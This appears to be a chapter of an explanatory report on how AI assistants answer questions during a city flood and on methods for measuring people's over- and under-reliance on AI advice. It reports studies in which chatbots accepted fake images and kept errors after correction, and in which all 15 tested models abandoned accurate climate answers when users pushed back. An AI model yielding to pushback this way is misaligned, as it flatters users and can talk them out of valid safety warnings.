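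If the phones are down, the family can't check the answer, but a plain answer is still better than none. The assistant could add a second listed shelter on the same dry route in case the first has closed. It should not include shelters mentioned only on social media unless it has no official information and says so. Old and new facts may get mixed together, so the assistant should say how recent the information for each address is.

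"Who caused it?" is the least urgent of the four questions and requires the most caution. Knowing the culprit's name would hardly help the resident this morning, while a false accusation could put someone in danger. If a right answer does only 0.1 units of good, a wrong one does 9 units of harm and silence does neither, the assistant would need to be about 99% sure before answering. A suitable reply is "Nobody has established the cause yet. The city says it will investigate", and it should leave out the names that are circulating.

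An assistant should not keep giving that reply once good evidence exists. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six rejected the premise. Answering that the cause was unclear would have helped the people spreading the lie. Some questions about causes are also questions about safety. If residents ask whether someone opened a dam gate, they may need to know whether more water is coming, and the assistant should treat that part as urgently as it treats the shelter.

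An assistant should abstain from judging whether a photograph is genuine, because Full Fact's list of chatbot errors gives little reason to trust its opinion. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of an aircraft window, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. The market fire was the only listed case of a chatbot dismissing something real as generated. But Full Fact investigates dubious posts, so its list can't show how often chatbots dismiss genuine pictures, which would be the more dangerous mistake during a flood.

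Authenticity is also the wrong test for many of these pictures, since several of the errors concerned genuine footage from another place or year, such as a Russian gas explosion that three models took for a fire in Belfast. The resident needs to know whether the levee has broken. A useful reply would be: "I can't tell whether this photo is genuine or recent. The county said at 8:40 that the levee was holding, and I have found nothing newer. If you live below it, be ready to leave, and go now if you see water rising." If the assistant finds the same picture in an article from 2019, it should say so plainly, since anyone can check that, and add that an old photo doesn't prove the levee is sound.

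### Correcting an answer already given

Some of these answers may be wrong by ten o'clock. A new official notice or fact check doesn't guarantee that an assistant will change its answer. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, every model that had accepted the fake aircraft window as real answered correctly. But Full Fact also lists six errors from after publication, five of which had persisted from before. In one answer, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly denied that he was mayor.

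The opposite failure is to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 AI models tested eventually dropped accurate answers about climate change when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). In a flood, an anxious or overconfident user could talk an assistant out of a valid warning. When a user disagrees, an assistant should therefore search again and change its answer only if it finds newer or better evidence. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better second answer when asked to recheck the evidence and sources.

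Suppose the utility reports contamination at 9:40, and the resident comes back at 10:00 to ask about the school. The assistant should correct its answer about the water before answering the question about the school: "The utility now says the tap water is contaminated. Its 9:40 notice replaces the 7:00 one I gave you. Don't drink the water, and throw away any drinks or ice you made with it this morning." The last instruction matters because the resident may already have acted on the earlier answer. The assistant should also say whether the facts changed or it made a mistake. If it misread the 7:00 notice, it should say so and not blame the utility.

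Many people will never ask a second question, and they may not see a correction because they have closed the conversation. A developer could record which replies relied on the seven o'clock notice and alert those users when the utility replaces it. That would mean storing who asked what during an emergency, which raises privacy concerns, and none of the tests described here included it. A simpler safeguard is to put a time limit in the original answer, such as "This was the latest at 9:00. Check again before you next drink the water." This also helps when a warning ends, since a resident who doesn't hear about it may keep boiling clean water for days.

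## How can over-reliance and under-reliance be measured?

Telling people how old a notice is, or when to check again, helps only if it changes what they do. To find out whether it does, a developer has to measure how often people act on right answers and how often they act on wrong ones. Asking people how much they trust the assistant is easier, but their replies are a poor guide to either rate.

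### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire records an attitude at one moment, usually after the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

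Behaviour can also change while trust ratings stay the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Average trust was almost the same with highlighting (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without it (4.45). But when people had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 39% of the time with highlighting and 30% without. That difference was only just statistically significant.

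Trust ratings can also rise without any difference in the AI's accuracy. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people classified shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was accurate, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. Among people who had also read that the AI's model had been updated, trust ended higher than it began, although the AI was no more accurate for them than for the others.

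Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether a change in trust was good for the user. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, 80 of them right. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers the user rejects, and the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers the user accepts. The user then catches the assistant in an obvious error, becomes warier, and gets another 100 answers, again with 80 right. Accepting a right answer scores 1, accepting a wrong one scores −3, and rejecting an answer and looking it up scores 0.4.

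| | Before the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 30% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 30% |
| Total score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 38 | 53.2 |
| Total score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 66 | 65.2 |

The first total is 76 − 42 + 4 = 38. Losing trust raises it to 53.2, because the user avoids eight more errors, which outweighs having to look up 20 more answers that were right. If a wrong answer subtracts only 1, losing trust barely changes the total. The two totals are equal when a wrong answer subtracts 1.1.

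This assumes the user can look things up. If the phones are down and rejecting an answer scores −1, the total falls from 24 to 0 even when a wrong answer scores −3. The same drop in trust can therefore help, hurt or make no difference, depending on the stakes and what other sources the user has.

### What the common measures count

The table counts acceptances, but a user who accepts the AI's answer may have already had the same answer in mind, rather than relying on the AI. Researchers therefore often ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

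Suppose that the 100 questions were all yes-or-no and that, before the visible error, the user guessed each answer alone. The user guessed correctly on 60 of the 80 questions that the assistant got right, and on 15 of the 20 that it got wrong. The user kept every guess that the assistant agreed with. Where they disagreed, the user switched to the assistant's answer 16 times when it was right and nine times when it was wrong.

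| Measure | Calculation | This user |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the assistant's ÷ all answers | 90/100 = 90% |
| Switching rate | Switches to the assistant's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 25/35 = 71% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right answer ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the assistant right | 16/20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right guesses kept ÷ cases where the user was first right and the assistant wrong | 6/15 = 40% |

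The user agreed with the assistant in 90% of cases, but had already reached the same answer in 65 of those 90. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance from such cases, so a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily indicate heavy reliance. The switching rate excludes these cases, but it doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR to measure the two kinds of switch separately. The measures also help to show where an error came from. Of the 14 wrong answers this user accepted, five matched the user's own mistakes, and in the other nine the user gave up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one.

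RAIR and RSR can each mislead on their own, since someone who always follows the AI gets a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But they also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, which RAIR alone would not have shown.

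RAIR and RSR also need a lot of data. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was normally right 86% of the time, but they picked 16 reviews on which it was right only half the time, so that people would see enough wrong advice. Participants working alone got just over half of the reviews right, so each person's RAIR and RSR were each calculated from only about four reviews. Both measures also require a first answer, which people rarely write down before asking an assistant outside the laboratory, and committing to one may make them less willing to change it.

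Studies can also use the same name for different calculations. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list for over-reliance is the number of right guesses a user gave up divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, this user's over-reliance is 9/35, or 26%, instead of 70%. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the denominators match.

For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

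|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the resident of the flooded city expects the river to peak at 3.0 metres, the assistant says 4.0 and the resident settles on 3.5, the weight is 0.5. Unlike a switching rate, the measure captures partial reliance, but it doesn't account for whether the advice was right or which way the resident moved. A resident who reacts against the advice and moves down to 2.5 metres also gets a weight of 0.5. One who starts at 3.9 and moves down to 3.5 gets a weight of 4, and the weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

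### Telling good answers from bad

A user can reduce over-reliance by getting better at spotting wrong answers or simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Psychologists call these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, though a "false alarm" in this sense has nothing to do with false warnings. Then

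- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion is negative when the user leans towards accepting answers and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

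In Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots, people who saw the standard AI judged 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones to be right during the first ten trials. In the last ten, the figures were 90% and 18%. Calculated from these group averages, d′ rose from about 0.6 (0.58 + 0.05) to about 2.2 (1.28 + 0.92), while the criterion changed little, from −0.27 to −0.18. These people became much better at telling when the AI was right without becoming much more or less inclined to believe it. When low confidence meant that the AI was probably right, people started with a d′ of about −0.4, which means they believed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, and finished at about 1.0.

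The user in the acceptance table changed in the opposite way. The visible error made the user stricter, raising the criterion from −1.1 to 0, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as sensitivity went from 1.12 to 1.05.

Whether stricter is better depends on the stakes. If sensitivity stays fixed, the best criterion is

c* = (1/d′) · log((share of answers that are wrong / share that are right) · (L/G))

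Here log is the natural logarithm, L is what the user loses by accepting a wrong answer instead of looking it up, and G is what the user gains by accepting a right one instead of looking it up. With a d′ of 1.1, the best criterion is about 0.3 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and about −0.5 when it is 1. With a penalty of 3, moving the criterion from −1.1 to 0 brought the user closer to the best value. With a penalty of 1, the same move took the user from too trusting to about equally too strict, so the score barely changed.

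When most of an AI's advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise their overall share of appropriate decisions, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this share by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

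An overall acceptance rate can also hide a change in how well people use advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified shapes or pictures with and without advice. They accepted 85.5% of correct advice and 45.2% of wrong advice. Some had read an instruction to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction made correct advice slightly less useful to them and did not clearly protect them from wrong advice. People accepted 77% of all advice with the instruction and 78% without it, so a developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that correct advice had become less useful.

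### How much each kind of mistake costs

Sensitivity and criterion describe a user's behaviour, but they don't say how much the user loses by it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the loss in points or money. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare four scores:

- R₀, the better of always following the AI and never following it
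- R, the score of an ideal user who makes the best use of every available clue
- Rₘ, the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI as often as the real user did, but chooses the best cases in which to do so
- B, the real user's score

Guo and colleagues define reliance loss, the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, as (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀). They define discrimination loss, the loss from following it on the wrong questions, as (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀).

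Suppose the resident and the assistant disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, the assistant is right on six, and its replies contain enough clues for an ideal user to score 10. Always following the assistant would score 6. The resident follows it seven times, five of them correctly, and is right on two of the other three questions, for a score of 7. An ideal user who had to follow the assistant seven times would score 9. Of the four points available above the baseline of 6, the resident gained one, lost one by following the assistant once too often, and lost two by following it on the wrong questions.

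Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than an ideal user would have, but almost all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping them see which answers were doubtful could therefore have improved their performance far more than making them more sceptical in general.

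In an experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual performance in every condition. Even the ideal user could hardly have done better than always following it.

The ideal user's score is hard to estimate. When every question is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on a given question, and a model fitted too closely to the data will make the ideal user look better than any real person could be. Grouping similar cases together reduces the problem, and Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they did this. The method uses "over-reliance" to mean following the AI too often overall, so a person can accept many wrong answers without over-relying in that sense.

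### Measuring the drop and the recovery

Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow reliance over time. To describe how an error affects reliance, a researcher needs to measure at least how far reliance drops and how many good answers follow before it recovers.

Interrupted time series analysis estimates the drop by comparing each person's behaviour before and after a known event. Dhuliawala and colleagues used it in their betting game, where five confident errors ended at item 15. Leaving out the terms for random variation, their model of the bet on item t is

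betₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ

Dₜ is 0 up to item 15 and 1 afterwards. The first two terms describe the person's starting level and any steady trend, so β₂ (−1.4 cents) is the sudden change that the trend doesn't explain.

A single step can't describe recovery because it treats the drop as permanent. A researcher can add a term β₃(t − 15)Dₜ for how fast bets climb back towards the old trend, which makes the recovery time −β₂/β₃ items. If bets dropped by 1.4 cents and regained 0.05 cents per item, recovery would take 28 items. In the actual game, bets did not climb back over the remaining 45 items. The AI was right on about 70% of those, so the data show only that recovery would have taken more than about 30 correct answers, if it came at all.

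Reporting the share of users who are back to their earlier level after 10, 20 and 40 good answers is more informative than reporting the average recovery. If half of the users recover fully and half never do, the average looks as if everyone had recovered halfway. Users who stopped using the assistant should count as not recovered, since leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it was.

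Pareek and colleagues recorded, for every image, whether people agreed with the AI, but they gave participants a trust questionnaire only three times, which is too seldom to show how many good answers it took to regain trust. Some of the images showed animals that few people can name, such as the markhor, so agreement on those images reflected trust more than knowledge.

Performance is a poor substitute for either measure. In Peters and Scharlau's study, the advice was right about 90% of the time, then gradually worsened to 45%, and then returned to 90%. People classified less accurately while the advice was bad, and returned to their earlier accuracy once it was good again. That doesn't show that their trust had recovered, since better advice would have raised their performance even if they trusted it somewhat less than before.

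A full return to old habits isn't always desirable either. When a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, the user in the acceptance table would do better to accept more of the right answers while still rejecting most of the wrong ones, which requires higher sensitivity.

### Assistants already in public use

All of these measures require knowing which answers were right and what the person did with them, and the developer of a public assistant often knows neither. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds that a conversation may contain no single moment when the user accepts or rejects anything. For example, the resident might follow the advice to boil the water, ignore the suggestion to ring the utility and forget the time of the notice.

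For written work, the same paper proposes measuring how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's final version. That could suit essays and computer code, but not the case of the resident at the tap, who writes nothing. For factual questions, it suggests recording whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. Often accepting answers but rarely checking them could be a warning sign of over-reliance.

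*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether logs of this kind reveal over-reliance. In the study, 77 people used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers had planted 11 errors in the chatbot's answers for the article and 20 in those for the trip, and they scored over-reliance on these two tasks as the share of the errors that remained in people's work.

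On the trip task, people who kept many errors typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. On the article task, people who read for a while before using the chatbot tended to show low over-reliance. But most behaviour did not distinguish high from low over-reliance. Software sorted the logs into 154 patterns, of which 54 passed the researchers' consistency checks and only 18 were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance.

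Some people who over-relied on the chatbot had hesitated and questioned it before accepting its answer. The researchers had told it to defend its errors, so asking it again was not a reliable check. A developer who counts every follow-up question as checking would overstate how careful people are. Logs also don't record what people do outside the chat. A resident who calls the water utility to check looks the same in the log as one who drinks the water, and a click on a source doesn't show that anyone read it.

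Follow-up surveys can fill part of that gap. A day or two after an answer about water, the developer could ask whether the person drank the water, boiled it or checked first. Asking about one answer should work better than asking about trust in general, but people misremember. In the medical experiment with hedges, participants overstated how much they had relied on their own reading of sources. People who fell ill or gave up on the assistant may also be the least likely to reply.

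*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* proposes counting someone as over-reliant if they depended on the assistant and did not achieve their goal. This makes sense for career advice, where there may be no right answer to compare with. For factual questions it introduces outcome bias, because a user can rely on the assistant sensibly and still be unlucky.

Planting errors gives the clearest measure, because the researcher knows which answers are wrong. In a laboratory, participants can consent, and researchers can correct the errors before anyone acts on them. Neither safeguard exists when a developer plants false answers in ordinary use. During a flood, a false answer that the water is safe could lead someone to drink contaminated water. Even a harmless planted error would reduce users' trust in the assistant, which may be needed later.

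A more defensible version would be a practice exercise for volunteers who know that some answers will be false and learn which ones at the end. The warning would probably make them more careful than usual, so the exercise would underestimate over-reliance. To test wording in live use without deliberately giving users false answers, a developer could present the same accurate information in different ways, such as with the time of the notice first or last, and see which version leads more people to check.

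Developers can also study real errors instead of planted ones, if someone later establishes the facts. When the utility reports contamination at 9:40, the developer can find the earlier replies that called the water safe. If the utility later determines that floodwater reached the pump at 8:15, only the replies sent after that time were wrong. The developer should also record whether each reply was reasonable given the notices available at the time, because a well-supported answer can still turn out false. The developer could then estimate over-reliance by asking the people who received wrong replies what they did. Estimating under-reliance would require asking the same of people whose water stayed clean, and official investigations are less likely to document those cases.

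Developers can also combine an audit of answers with a separate study of users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies how often a model is confidently wrong by how often people rely on confident answers. People relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time, and the resulting overreliance risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, both older models. The method doesn't require tracking individual users, but it assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, so it overstates the risk when people can spot some errors.

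Whichever method a developer uses, over-reliance is harder to measure when the assistant is good, because only wrong answers count towards it. If 4% of answers are wrong, 1,000 checked answers include about 40 errors. If users accept half of those errors, the estimate of over-reliance is 50%, give or take 15 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to five points would require about 380 errors, or roughly 9,600 checked answers. One flood in a small city is unlikely to produce that many, so a developer would have to pool results from many emergencies, in which people had different things to lose and different sources to check.
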